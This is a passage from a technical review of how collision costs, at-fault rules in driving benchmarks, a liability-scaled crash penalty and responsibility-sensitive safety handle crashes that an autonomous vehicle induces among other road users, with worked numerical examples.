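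In the multi-agent tasks, chance adds to the measured delay. The three other language-model drivers choose their actions partly at random, so they could behave differently in a second run even if the ego vehicle did the same thing. The delay measures count lost time but don't subtract gained time, so if one car arrives 3 s later than in the baseline and another 3 s earlier, the measured delay is 3 s instead of zero. Running the baseline twice with SUMO's driver would show how much delay chance alone produces.

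Chance matters even more for collisions because there are so few. The multi-agent tasks contain at most about 425 surrounding trips, so an increase of 1.25 percentage points is about five vehicles. As an ego driver, Qwen3.8-27B had five collisions in 112 tasks. It drives three surrounding cars in each of the 32 multi-agent tasks, or 96 in all. At the same rate, those 96 cars would have about four collisions in total, whoever drove the ego vehicle. A few more or fewer collisions could change the order of the models.

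The same caution applies to the good result for Qwen3.8-Max, whose surrounding collision rate fell below the baseline. Vehicles also collided in the baseline runs. Qwen3.8-Max may have prevented some of those crashes by driving well, or the other cars may have happened to make fewer mistakes.

### Selfish, or just bad at driving?

The language models in VehicleArena did not learn to drive from an ego-only cost. They had instructions, tools and a passenger to serve, and they may have harmed other traffic through poor judgement. GPT-5.6-Sol, for instance, also seldom reached its own destination, which fits poor judgement better than successful selfishness.

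Some of the delay to others may come from obeying the passenger. Passengers sometimes asked the car to go slowly, for example at about 20 km/h in fog, while SUMO's driver received no such requests. When Yang and colleagues removed the ego vehicle's passenger, Kimi-K3 completed 59.8 percent of its trips instead of 48.2 percent, and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 63.4 percent instead of 50.0 percent.

The training experiments have a different limit. Their selfish agents ignored other people's progress and convenience as well as their crashes. The table sorts the experiments by what the agent's objective included:

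| | Counts only the agent's own crashes | Counts other people's crashes too |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts only the agent's own progress** | Poots's selfish agent; Valiente and colleagues' egoistic cars | None of these experiments |
| **Counts other people's progress or room too** | Poots's agent with equal weights | Valiente and colleagues' altruistic cars |

Poots compared the two cells in the left column, which have the same crash penalty and differ only in whether the agent considers other drivers' room. Valiente and colleagues compared opposite corners, which differ in both respects. To measure the effect of an ego-only cost, a researcher has to compare the two cells in the top row, where only the crash penalty differs.

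Li and Okhrin's experiment came closest to answering this question because it varied whose risk the cost included, but neither of its costs covered a crash between two other cars.

### An experiment that would isolate the cost

A direct test would train two groups of agents with the same reward for their own progress, learning method and traffic. The first group would have the ego-only cost, and the second would also have a cost for crashes among nearby road users. Each group would need several agents trained from different random seeds, because two runs of the same training can produce agents that drive noticeably differently.

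For induced crashes to be possible, the simulation would need realistic reaction times, some tailgating drivers, wrecks that stay on the road, and runs that continue for at least 10 s after the ego vehicle has finished.

The same cost budget would be stricter for the second group, which might then look safer only because it drives less. To avoid this, researchers could train agents at several budgets and compare those that make equally fast progress.

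In the test, every agent would drive the same new scenes, and the other drivers' random choices would be kept the same as far as possible. The main result would be the number of crashes that did not involve the ego vehicle, with ego collisions reported separately. Yang and colleagues' matched runs provide most of the method, but the test would need far more runs because induced crashes are likely to be rare.

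A third group of agents, trained with an ego-only cost and a reward for other people's progress, would test whether that reward is enough to prevent the crashes. If it is, designers might not need to detect crashes among other road users during training. If the first two groups caused equally many crashes, that would suggest that in such traffic the risk to the ego vehicle already discourages most driving that endangers others.

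## What changes if only at-fault collisions are charged?

An at-fault cost leaves out collisions such as another car running into the ego vehicle at a red light. It usually assigns fault by a simple rule based on where the two vehicles touched and whether they were moving. Two widely used benchmarks, nuPlan and NAVSIM, score driving this way, while an experiment called ROAD used blame to set the penalty during training.

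### The rule in nuPlan and NAVSIM

The metric description for nuPlan (2023) uses "at fault" as shorthand for collisions that a properly working planner should have prevented. It divides the ego vehicle's collisions into five cases:

- If the ego vehicle is stationary, it is not at fault.
- If the other road user or object is stationary, the ego vehicle is at fault for driving into it.
- If the front of the ego vehicle hits a moving road user, the ego vehicle is at fault.
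- If a moving road user hits the ego vehicle from behind, the ego vehicle is not at fault.
- If the two collide side-on, the ego vehicle is at fault only when it is not fully inside one lane, for example because it is changing lanes.

The rule for side contact in an intersection is less clear. In nuPlan's description, a car is not at fault if it is fully inside a lane connector, the path that links two lanes across an intersection. But *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* describes the nuPlan rule as counting any side collision in an intersection or across several lanes as at-fault. The same crash could therefore be at-fault under one description and not under the other.

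NAVSIM is a later benchmark that moves the ego vehicle along a planned path for 4 s while other road users repeat their recorded movements. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues) lists the same three at-fault cases: contact with a stationary object, front contact, and side contact in an intersection or across lanes.

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) adapts NAVSIM's rule to test how driving models react to obstacles in their path. Its version is an ordered list of cases, and the first case that matches determines fault. A contact counts as from behind if the other road user's centre lies more than 150° from the direction the ego vehicle faces, measured from the ego vehicle's rear axle. The first case exempts an ego vehicle that is stopped, defined as moving at no more than 0.05 m/s. A car that has stopped across someone else's lane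 is therefore never at fault when that driver hits it, even if it had no good reason to stop there.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that nuPlan multiplies the collision score by a weighted average for progress, comfort and other qualities. A drive that would otherwise score 0.9 falls to 0 if the ego vehicle is at fault for hitting a car, a pedestrian or a cyclist, and to 0.45 if it hits one traffic cone. If another car hits the ego vehicle from behind, the collision score does not change.

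### Why the rule exists

Dauner and colleagues explain that the benchmarks penalise only at-fault collisions because most of the surrounding traffic cannot react. Suppose the human driver in a recording travelled at 12 m/s, with another car following 15 m behind at the same speed. If the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s instead, the recorded car gains 2 m on it every second and hits it after 7.5 s, whereas a real driver would have slowed down. If this collision counted, the agent would be penalised for braking whenever a recorded car was close behind, and it would learn to copy the human driver's speed.

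This reason is weaker when the traffic reacts to the ego vehicle, but nuPlan uses the same rule in its challenge with reactive cars. Those cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which can brake harder than a real car. If one still hits the ego vehicle from behind, the ego vehicle may have left it almost no room, yet the rule does not count the collision as the ego vehicle's fault.

The rule can also blame the ego vehicle unfairly. Dauner and colleagues point out that another car enters the nuPlan simulation only when the recording vehicle's sensors detected it. If the ego vehicle has left the recorded path, the car can appear directly in front of it. Even the recorded human drives scored 99 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, while the researchers' own planner scored 98. Dauner and colleagues also trace many apparent failures by human drivers in NAVSIM to misplaced boxes around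 other objects or to an overestimate of the ego vehicle's size. A one-point difference between two planners is therefore weak evidence that one drives more safely than the other.

The timing of collision checks can also affect which vehicle is judged at fault. Many driving models output a position only every half second. A car closing at 10 m/s gains 5 m in that time, so it may be behind the ego vehicle at one check and overlap most of it at the next. Theodoridis and colleagues warn that checking only at those moments can misclassify the contact and therefore the fault. They filled in the path between positions and checked for contact 100 times a second.

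### Stricter rules for pedestrians and lane changes

If the ego vehicle overtakes a cyclist within a single lane and scrapes them with its side, nuPlan's rule does not treat it as at fault, because it stayed in its lane. Theodoridis and colleagues instead counted any side contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as at fault if the ego vehicle is moving. They also removed the exemption for rear contact when the ego vehicle is reversing.

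BehaviorBench, by Distelzweig and colleagues, goes further and always counts contact with a vulnerable road user as at fault. It also counts a hit from behind as at fault if the ego vehicle is changing lanes at the time. The ego vehicle is considered to be changing lanes if it overlaps at least two of the map's lane lines and has drifted more than 0.3 m sideways. Requiring both conditions avoids false blame on curved or narrow roads.

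| Contact | nuPlan | *ReactBench-AD* | BehaviorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moving car hits the stopped ego vehicle | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| Ego vehicle hits a stationary car | At fault | At fault | At fault |
| Ego vehicle's front hits a moving car | At fault | At fault | At fault if the gap was closing faster than 0.5 m/s |
| Side contact with a car, ego vehicle inside one lane | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault |
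| Side contact with a car during a lane change | At fault | At fault | At fault |
| Side contact with a moving cyclist, ego vehicle inside one lane | Not at fault | At fault | At fault |
| A car hits the moving ego vehicle from behind | Not at fault | Not at fault unless the ego vehicle is reversing | At fault only during a lane change |

BehaviorBench's pedestrians and cyclists repeat recorded movements, so they cannot avoid the ego vehicle any more than a recorded car can. The argument for exempting hits by recorded cars would therefore exempt some of these contacts too. Distelzweig and colleagues count them all, accepting that the ego vehicle will sometimes be blamed when it could have done nothing, so as not to ignore cases where it did endanger someone. Their description leaves unclear whether a collision counts when a cyclist rides into a stopped ego vehicle, because both the exemption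 for stopped cars and the rule that contact with cyclists always counts would apply.

How much these details matter depends on the test. Theodoridis and colleagues had no lane maps for one of their two datasets, so on that dataset they never counted side contact with a vehicle as at fault. Counting all such contact as at fault would have changed at most one of 12,540 results per driving model, because nearly all the relevant collisions were with an object straight ahead. The rules differ most for merging and lane changes.

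### A cut-in completed just before the impact

In the three-car example under log replay, car B hits the ego vehicle from behind 2.4 s after the ego vehicle starts to cut in.

Under nuPlan's rule, this is a rear collision and the ego vehicle is not at fault. Under BehaviorBench's rule, fault depends on how quickly the ego vehicle changed lanes. If it moves 3.5 m sideways at a steady rate over 4 s, it has moved 2.1 m when B hits it and is at fault because it is still across the lane marking. If it makes the same move in 2 s, it is not at fault because it is already driving straight in the new lane.

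The second lane change is more abrupt and gives B's driver less warning. An agent trained with this rule as its cost could therefore lower the cost by cutting in faster. (Distelzweig and colleagues use the rule only for scoring, and their training reward penalises every collision the ego vehicle has.) Checking the few seconds before the impact would remove this loophole, but it would require a rule for how large a gap the ego vehicle should have left, such as the one in responsibility-sensitive safety.

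An at-fault cost can thus remove the deterrent that log replay normally provides against such cut-ins. nuPlan's separate measure for near misses does not replace this deterrent, because it excludes cars behind the ego vehicle. The measure lowers the score if the ego vehicle would hit something else within 0.95 s at current speeds. If the ego vehicle settles into the lane 8 m ahead of a car closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 0.8 s, but the score does not change.

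### Crashes that never reach the fault test

In the notation used for the ego-only cost, the at-fault cost multiplies each of the ego vehicle's collisions by a fault factor *f*:

$$c_{\text{fault}}(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k(t)\,\mathbf{1}_{0k}(t), \qquad 0 \le f_k(t) \le 1$$

In nuPlan and BehaviorBench, *f* is either 0 or 1, so the at-fault cost can never exceed the ego-only cost. Changing the rule changes only *f*. The crash between B and C is not in the sum, so no choice of *f* can make it count. The definition of a collision in nuPlan's documentation also excludes this crash, because it requires the ego vehicle's box to overlap another.

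The at-fault cost also provides less indirect protection than an ego-only cost. If C pushes B into the back of the ego vehicle, the ego-only cost counts that second impact, but nuPlan's rule does not count it because it comes from behind.

Benchmarks can record crashes between other road users when their purpose calls for it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) evaluates the models that control background traffic, partly by how often those road users collide with other objects. It also counts a background vehicle as at fault if, for example, its front bumper hits the automated car, even if the automated car cut in front of it.

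### ROAD: a crash penalty scaled by blame

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROAD*, trained agents with a penalty based on responsibility under traffic law. They used the MetaDrive simulator, with one set of agents for intersections and another for roundabouts. A baseline agent lost 20 points for any collision. For the other agents, the penalty was:

$$r_{\text{crash}} = \lambda \times P_{\text{baseline}} \times L$$

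*P*_baseline is −20, and λ is a scaling factor that Chen and colleagues set to 1 (it is not the multiplier from constrained training). The liability ratio *L* is 1 if the ego vehicle has primary responsibility, 0.5 if responsibility is shared equally and 0 if the ego vehicle has secondary responsibility. Secondary responsibility normally means the smaller share of the blame, so an agent can contribute to a crash and receive no crash penalty.

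The rest of the reward was the same for both kinds of agent. It included small rewards for progress, speed and staying near the middle of the lane, 40 points for arriving, and a 20-point deduction when a drive ended early.

To assign responsibility, Chen and colleagues first had a large language model turn China's road traffic regulations into a database. It contained 93 driving scenes, 92 rules, and 93 entries for the facts needed to apply them. They then collected pictures of simulated collisions and labelled each one in four steps:

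1. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, identified the type of scene.
2. The system looked up the relevant rules and the facts they required.
3. The vision-language model looked for those facts in the picture.
4. A language model used the rules and facts to rate the ego vehicle's responsibility from 0 to 10.

Running these models after every crash in training would have taken a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues trained a smaller image classifier to set the penalty. They used about 7,700 labelled images from intersections and 5,900 from roundabouts.

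### How reliable are the labels?

In the two validation sets, the labelling method was correct for 80 of 101 pictures of intersection crashes (79.2 percent) and 174 of 223 pictures of roundabout crashes (78.0 percent). OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the database, was correct for 63.4 and 68.6 percent. Only 9 of the intersection pictures and 6 of the roundabout pictures showed shared responsibility, too few to tell how well the method handles that category. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they established the correct answers.

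Labels that are 79 percent accurate weaken the training signal considerably. If every mistake confuses primary with secondary responsibility, equally often in both directions, the agent loses an average of 0.79 × 20 = 15.8 points for a crash that was mainly its own fault and 4.2 points for one that was mainly the other driver's. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 11.6. The classifier trained on these labels can add errors of its own.

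A still picture also does not directly show how fast each vehicle was moving, which some of the rules depend on. It does not show what happened a second earlier either. If the ego vehicle has just cut in, the picture may show one car touching the back of another in the same lane, as it would after a crash caused by tailgating.

Judging fault is difficult even with better evidence. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *AED* that real accidents often need human experts to determine responsibility. Their system, which trains simulated cars to expose flaws in a driving policy, relied partly on people watching videos of the simulated accidents to choose between reward functions.

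### Which crashes became rarer?

Chen and colleagues trained five agents for each combination of penalty and road type, 20 in all. The agents with the liability-based penalty crashed less and reached their destination more often. Multiplying each crash rate by the reported shares of responsibility gives the last three rows of this table, which are a calculation from the paper's averages and not figures it reports:

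| Percentage of episodes | Intersection, flat penalty | Intersection, liability penalty | Roundabout, flat penalty | Roundabout, liability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 65.0 | 73.2 | 42.8 | 54.0 |
| Crashed | 35.0 | 26.8 | 56.8 | 45.6 |
| Crashed, primary responsibility | 20.0 | 11.7 | 32.1 | 23.2 |
| Crashed, shared responsibility | 3.1 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Crashed, secondary responsibility | 12.0 | 13.9 | 16.8 | 17.3 |

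The whole improvement came from a reduction in crashes for which the ego vehicle had primary or shared responsibility. Crashes for which it had secondary responsibility, which carried no penalty, became slightly more common. This is what we would expect if an agent no longer acts to avoid crashes that are mainly someone else's fault.

But the increases are only 1.9 and 0.5 percentage points, and Chen and colleagues do not report how much results varied among the five agents in each group. The increases could also arise because a crash ends the episode, so an agent that causes fewer crashes spends longer on the road, where others can hit it. Among episodes without a primary or shared-responsibility crash, the rate of secondary-responsibility crashes at intersections was 15.6 percent with the flat penalty and 15.9 percent with the liability penalty. At roundabouts it fell from 28.0 to 24.1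 percent. On this measure, there is little sign that the agents became more careless about other drivers' mistakes.

It is also unclear how much of the overall improvement came from assigning blame. The liability ratio lowered the average crash penalty from 20 points to roughly 9 to 13, depending on the mix of crashes, and a large flat penalty can slow learning, as Knox and colleagues warned. A third group with a flat penalty of about 11 points would have shown whether a smaller penalty alone was enough.

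The paper does not say who or what assigned responsibility in the final tests. If it was the classifier used in training, some of the apparent drop in primary responsibility could come from agents learning to crash in ways that the classifier misclassifies. The fall in total crashes does not depend on the classifier, so that result is more reliable. Even the better agents crashed in more than a quarter of their drives at intersections and almost half at roundabouts, so the results may not apply to agents that drive well.

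### Insisting on the right of way

Chen and colleagues also observed the agents in scenes outside the training set. The liability-trained agent waited for oncoming traffic when turning left and gave way to cars already in a roundabout. It hesitated less than the baseline agent when driving straight across an intersection. According to the researchers, a car coming from the right would have to yield, so the agent expected the other driver to be mainly responsible for any collision.

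That explanation conflicts with the usual right-of-way rule. Where people drive on the right, including in China, drivers at an intersection without signs or signals usually give way to a car coming from the right. Either Chen and colleagues described the rule backwards or the agent took priority when it should have given way.

An agent with priority has good reasons to use it. Other drivers expect it to go, and repeated needless stops can confuse them or hold up traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues tested their cautious, normal and aggressive drivers among Intelligent Driver Model cars. The aggressive driver had the most collisions, but the cautious one had slightly more than the normal one. The researchers think hesitating in dense traffic can provoke unsafe encounters.

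Priority does not make a crash harmless, though, and a driver who can see that another car is not going to stop should brake. A liability-based penalty weakens the incentive to do so. Suppose driving on instead of braking is worth 3 points, and a crash would lose the agent 50 points that it could have earned on the rest of the drive. With the flat penalty of 20, a crash costs 70 points in all, so driving on pays if the chance of a crash is below 3/70, or about 4.3 percent. If the other driver would have primary responsibility, a crash costs the liability-trained agent only 50 points, and the limit rises to 6 percent. (If the deduction for ending early also applies to crashes, the limits are 3.3 and 4.3 percent.)

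With these invented numbers, the agent accepts more risk but still has an incentive to avoid crashes, because a crash ends the drive and loses the remaining reward. That incentive would be weaker near the end of a route, where less reward remains, or in a simulator that lets the drive continue after a collision.

A cost budget has a similar weakness. It does not count collisions that are others' fault, so a policy can meet the budget no matter how many of those collisions it has.

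Chen and colleagues could have kept some incentive for the agent to avoid crashes that were mainly the other driver's fault by setting the ratio for secondary responsibility above zero. With a ratio of 0.25, for instance, the agent would lose 5 points for such a crash and still lose 20 for one that was mainly its own fault. They did not test this. A rule based on contact could do the same by applying a small penalty to every ego collision and a larger one to those where the agent is at fault.

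Safety tests can overlook the same collisions as training. Qiu and colleagues count an accident as an effective discovery only if the tested policy is responsible for it, and they train a filter to discard the others. The filter keeps unavoidable crashes from filling the results, but it can also discard crashes that the tested car did not cause but could have avoided by braking.

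## Does responsibility-sensitive safety close the gap?

At-fault rules apply only after something has hit the ego vehicle, whereas responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) applies to how a driver behaves before any contact. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed RSS as a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

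No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. On a busy highway, a car with others on every side cannot stop one of them from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aimed for a car that never causes a crash, and started from five rules:

- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way.
- Be careful where you cannot see.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

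### The safe distance

The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. It has to be long enough for the worst case that the rear driver should reasonably expect. In that case the front car suddenly brakes hard, the rear car speeds up until its driver responds, and the rear car then brakes only moderately. The minimum gap is:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

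| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *v_r*, *v_f* | Speeds of the rear and front cars |
| ρ | Response time of the rear driver |
| *a*_accel | Hardest acceleration by the rear car during the response time |
| *b*_min | Braking that the rear car must at least achieve afterwards |
| *b*_max | Hardest braking expected of the front car |
| [ ]₊ | Replace a negative result with zero |

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before its driver responds. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which the rear car can also use to stop.

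When the gap falls below *d*_min, RSS prescribes a proper response for both cars. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a*_accel during the response time and must then brake at no less than *b*_min until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than *b*_max.

### When a lane change is reckless

RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, which must leave a small margin between two cars if both accelerate sideways towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways. With a response time of 1 s, sideways acceleration of at most 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of at least 0.4 m/s², two cars driving straight in neighbouring lanes need 0.3 m between them, plus the margin. If one of them moves over at 0.875 m/s, which takes it across a 3.5 m lane in 4 s, they need about 2.6 m plus the margin. The space between cars in neighbouring lanes is often less than 2 m.

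Under responsibility-sensitive safety, a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses this definition. Cars side by side are too close lengthwise, but they are not in a dangerous situation as long as the sideways distance is safe. The same is true of cars in a queue, which are too close sideways, as long as the lengthwise distance is safe.

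The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car closes in from behind in the same lane, the lengthwise distance becomes unsafe last and the rear car has to brake. If a car moves over in front of another without enough room, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last and the car changing lanes has to stop moving over. The other driver is already going straight and has no sideways movement to correct. Under this rule against reckless cut-ins, a driver may change lanes only where the lengthwise gap is safe.

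Changing lanes faster can help a driver get around BehaviorBench's fault rule, but not this RSS rule. A higher sideways speed increases the sideways distance needed between the cars, so the situation becomes dangerous sooner. RSS also limits sideways acceleration, even during the response time.

If someone else fails to respond properly, RSS still requires any driver, including the one in the other lane, to brake or steer to avoid the crash if they can do so without breaking a duty to anyone else. A cost based on RSS could therefore penalise an agent that insists on its right of way, which the liability-based penalty in ROAD did only weakly.

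### Blame, and the promise of no crashes

Under responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a driver is responsible for a crash if that driver did not make the proper response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone responds properly, no crash occurs.

The proof considers two cars at a time. Before they can collide, the situation between them must first become dangerous. Until that moment, at least one of the distances was safe, and a safe distance is by definition long enough for the proper response to work. The two cars therefore return to safety or stop before touching, and the same argument applies the next time the situation becomes dangerous. Each duty only limits how a car may accelerate or steer, and the limits for different neighbours do not conflict, so a car can satisfy all of them at once. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the cars in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for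 moving systems, and gives a computer-checked proof that they do not collide under the lengthwise rules.

The RSS guarantee depends on everyone following the rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to do so exactly at all times, but uses RSS to work out who was responsible when they do not. Qi (2024) concludes in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* that RSS alone cannot guarantee safety among human drivers.

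### The verdict on the three-car example

In the example, the ego vehicle cuts in at 20 m/s, 24 m ahead of car B, while car C follows 10 m behind B. Both B and C are travelling at 30 m/s. Take a response time of 1 s, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s². The safe distances are:

$$d_{\text{B behind ego}} = 30 + 1 + \frac{32^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 134 \text{ m}$$

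$$d_{\text{C behind B}} = 30 + 1 + \frac{32^2}{8} - \frac{30^2}{16} \approx 103 \text{ m}$$

The ego vehicle left 110 m too little room and should have stopped moving over. C was already in breach before the cut-in because it was 93 m too close to B and was not braking. B did nothing wrong, because it braked for the ego vehicle after 1 s at 5 m/s², below the maximum of 8 m/s².

Under RSS, the cut-in counts as a breach based on positions and speeds alone, before any contact. Keeping the required distance would also have protected C. Suppose the ego vehicle had cut in 135 m ahead of B. After the response time, B would have had to brake at 4 m/s² for about 0.4 s, and could then have kept a safe gap by braking at about 1 m/s². If C's driver had reacted and braked as in the example, C would have closed on B by only about 3 m.

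However, a breach is different from responsibility for the crash. Of the two cars that collided, B and C, only C had failed to respond properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a car approaches a stopped car too fast and swerves away at the last moment. The driver behind, who could not see the stopped car, crashes into that car. They write that the car that swerved had not responded properly, but it is unclear whether anyone can blame it, since it was not involved in the collision.

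A designer who uses RSS only to assign blame for collisions would therefore miss the ego vehicle's part in both cases. To penalize the ego vehicle for the cut-in, the cost function has to include breaches of the RSS rules.

### How much depends on the parameters?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the response time and the acceleration and braking limits. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open software library that implements RSS, describes these values as undefined and open for discussion or regulation. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) treats them as expressing a balance between safety and usefulness that can differ between cultures.

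The table recalculates the example with more lenient assumptions:

| Assumptions | Gap B needs (actual gap 24 m) | Gap C needs (actual gap 10 m) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 134 m | 103 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 101 m | 70 m |
| Response time of 1 s, rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 70 m | 39 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s, no acceleration, rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 40 m | 9 m |
| Instant response, no acceleration, rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 31 m | 0 m |

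The ego vehicle violates the safe distance in every row because B is so much faster. C's distance becomes acceptable under the two most lenient sets of assumptions, though C's driver reacted much more slowly than those assumptions allow.

The parameters matter more when the speeds are similar. If the ego vehicle had cut in 24 m ahead of B at B's speed, the cars behind would not have crashed. B would then need the same gap as C does in the table, so this harmless cut-in would break the rule under the parameters in the first three rows but not the last two.

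An automated car's fast reactions shorten the distance it needs when following another car, but they don't make a tighter cut-in safe, because the driver behind has to respond. A designer who uses the same short response time for both cases would allow the automated car to cut in too closely in front of human drivers.

### Too cautious for dense traffic?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not want cars to wait for a gap they can enter without disturbing anyone else, because that would block traffic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) lists this as a sixth RSS rule. RSS thus lets the ego vehicle make B slow down if B has enough room to do so.

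With the parameters in the first row, that room is rarely available on a busy highway. At 30 m/s, every car has to stay 103 m behind the one ahead, so a lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour. The Intelligent Driver Model's desired gap of 46 m allows about 2,100, but every car keeping that gap would violate RSS. A car changing lanes at the same speed needs 103 m both ahead and behind, or a total gap of about 210 m.

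In their discussion of hidden obstacles, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that would require a gap of about 45 m at 30 m/s, because people commonly follow much more closely. Parameters that require 103 m are impractical for the same reason.

In Hassanin, Wang and colleagues' *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, modified versions of RSS reduced this caution in simulated freeway car-following, allowing higher average speeds and smaller gaps than the original. Compared with human drivers, RSS made at least 80 percent of safety-critical events less severe. With one of the modified versions, the average shortest time to collision rose from 1.65 s to 4.08 s for most of these events. This supports using RSS to set following distance, but the study did not test what happens behind a car that cuts in.

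Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* that whether a position is safe depends on what the other driver might do, and that assuming the worst the other car can physically do leads to excessive caution. They instead used recorded highway driving to learn what people do when their safety is threatened, and the resulting safety measure was less conservative than common alternatives. Like RSS, it considered the ego vehicle and one other car at a time.

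### Two cars at a time, in a line of three

The pairwise approach handles a line of cars correctly if every driver keeps the required distance. C's safe distance allows for B braking as hard as 8 m/s² for any reason. The delays that Lucas-Estañ and colleagues describe accumulating down a line of traffic do no harm, because each gap is long enough to cover the following driver's delay.

If C is tailgating, responsibility-sensitive safety doesn't require the cars ahead to adjust for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a front car to speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind. They rejected the idea because the front car might also have to brake for someone ahead. To resolve such conflicts, a car would have to consider all its neighbours together, which takes more computing power and requires a different proof.

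This leaves a class of induced crashes in which the ego vehicle keeps every required distance. Suppose the ego vehicle and vehicles B and C are travelling at 30 m/s in one lane. B is 110 m behind the ego vehicle, more than the required 103 m, and C is 10 m behind B. The ego vehicle detects an obstacle that does not exist and brakes to a stop at 7 m/s².

B's driver reacts after 1 s and brakes at 4 m/s², which is enough to stop well short of the ego vehicle. C's driver starts to brake 1.5 s after B does, at 6 m/s². The gap between them, *t* seconds after B starts braking, is then:

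$$10 - 2t^2 + 3(t - 1.5)^2 = t^2 - 9t + 16.75$$

It reaches zero after about 2.6 s, and C hits B while travelling 3.7 m/s faster. The ego vehicle has not breached RSS, which only requires a front car to brake no harder than 8 m/s². But this is an induced crash, because it would not have happened if the ego vehicle had driven on. An RSS cost of zero is therefore as uninformative here as an ego-only cost of zero.

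RSS penalises the reckless cut-in but not an emergency stop for a child, a distinction that an earlier example called for. But it treats stopping for a child the same as stopping for no reason, and lowering the braking limit would discourage both. A designer could add a separate penalty for hard braking without a reason, though the simulator would then have to determine whether there was one.

The guarantee does not help identify the ego vehicle's part in such crashes. It implies that someone broke the rules in every collision. In this case C did, even though the ego vehicle could have prevented the collision by not braking.

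### Pedestrians out of sight

RSS treats pedestrians much as it treats cars, with different parameters and rules of priority. For example, a pedestrian standing on a residential street, with a delay of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², could move half a metre before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. At a crossing with lights, a car with a green light may assume that a pedestrian on the pavement will wait. If the pedestrian steps out, the car must brake if it still has room to stop, and is not responsible for hitting the pedestrian if it doesn't.

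Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person could be hidden behind an obstacle, but would move only at a reasonable speed. Without that limit, a driver could never pass a parked van, because a child might always run out too fast to avoid. Someone therefore has to decide how fast a hidden child might reasonably run. *A Deontic Logic Analysis* leaves the rules on visibility and on avoiding crashes out of its formal treatment on the grounds that they are too vague.

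In the earlier overtaking example, the ego vehicle stops for a pedestrian and hides the pedestrian from a driver who pulls out to pass. The overtaking driver has the duty to expect a hidden pedestrian. RSS requires a car to be careful when others may not be able to see it, but the ego vehicle is in plain view. It has no duty to stop further back to keep the pedestrian visible to others, so an RSS cost would be zero, like the ego-only cost.

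### Reward, constraint or filter

To use RSS in reinforcement learning, a designer first has to turn breaches into a number. Let *D*₀ₖ be 1 if the situation between the ego vehicle and road user *k* is dangerous, and let *V*₀ₖ be 1 if the ego vehicle is not making its proper response to *k*. Otherwise each is 0. A simple breach cost is:

$$c_{\text{RSS}}(t) = \max_{1 \le k \le n} D_{0k}(t)\, V_{0k}(t)$$

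Like the ego-only cost, the breach cost only considers pairs that include the ego vehicle. It counts the cut-in because the cut-in breaks a duty to B, but it does not count the collision between B and C. It can therefore detect one cause of induced crashes, but not the crashes themselves.

The factor *V* is necessary because a cost that counted every dangerous situation would penalize the ego vehicle whenever someone tailgated it. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) used a simpler cost of this kind to train cars to merge from a ramp. It includes a collision term and a term that grows as the time to collision with the nearest car ahead or behind gets shorter. In the three-car example, B would reach the ego vehicle in 2.4 s, so the cut-in would have a cost. But the ego vehicle would also incur a cost if it was keeping to its lane and a careless driver approached from behind. Once B had slowed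 to the ego vehicle's speed, 4 m behind it, the time-to-collision term would be zero because the gap was no longer closing.

A breach cost gives the agent more to learn from than a crash count, because breaches are far more common than crashes. It also works in log replay, because the simulator needs only the positions and speeds at the moment of the cut-in. The cost therefore applies even if the traffic could not have produced the crash or the drive would have ended before it happened.

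If responsibility-sensitive safety is a reward term, each breach lowers the score, but an agent can still learn to make a reckless cut-in when it saves enough time. If it is a constraint, breaches count towards a cost budget, which has to allow for how long they last. Suppose a simulator runs ten steps a second and each step in breach adds 1 to the cost. A cut-in that is in breach for 3 s then has a cost of 30, so a budget of 30 would allow one such cut-in per drive.

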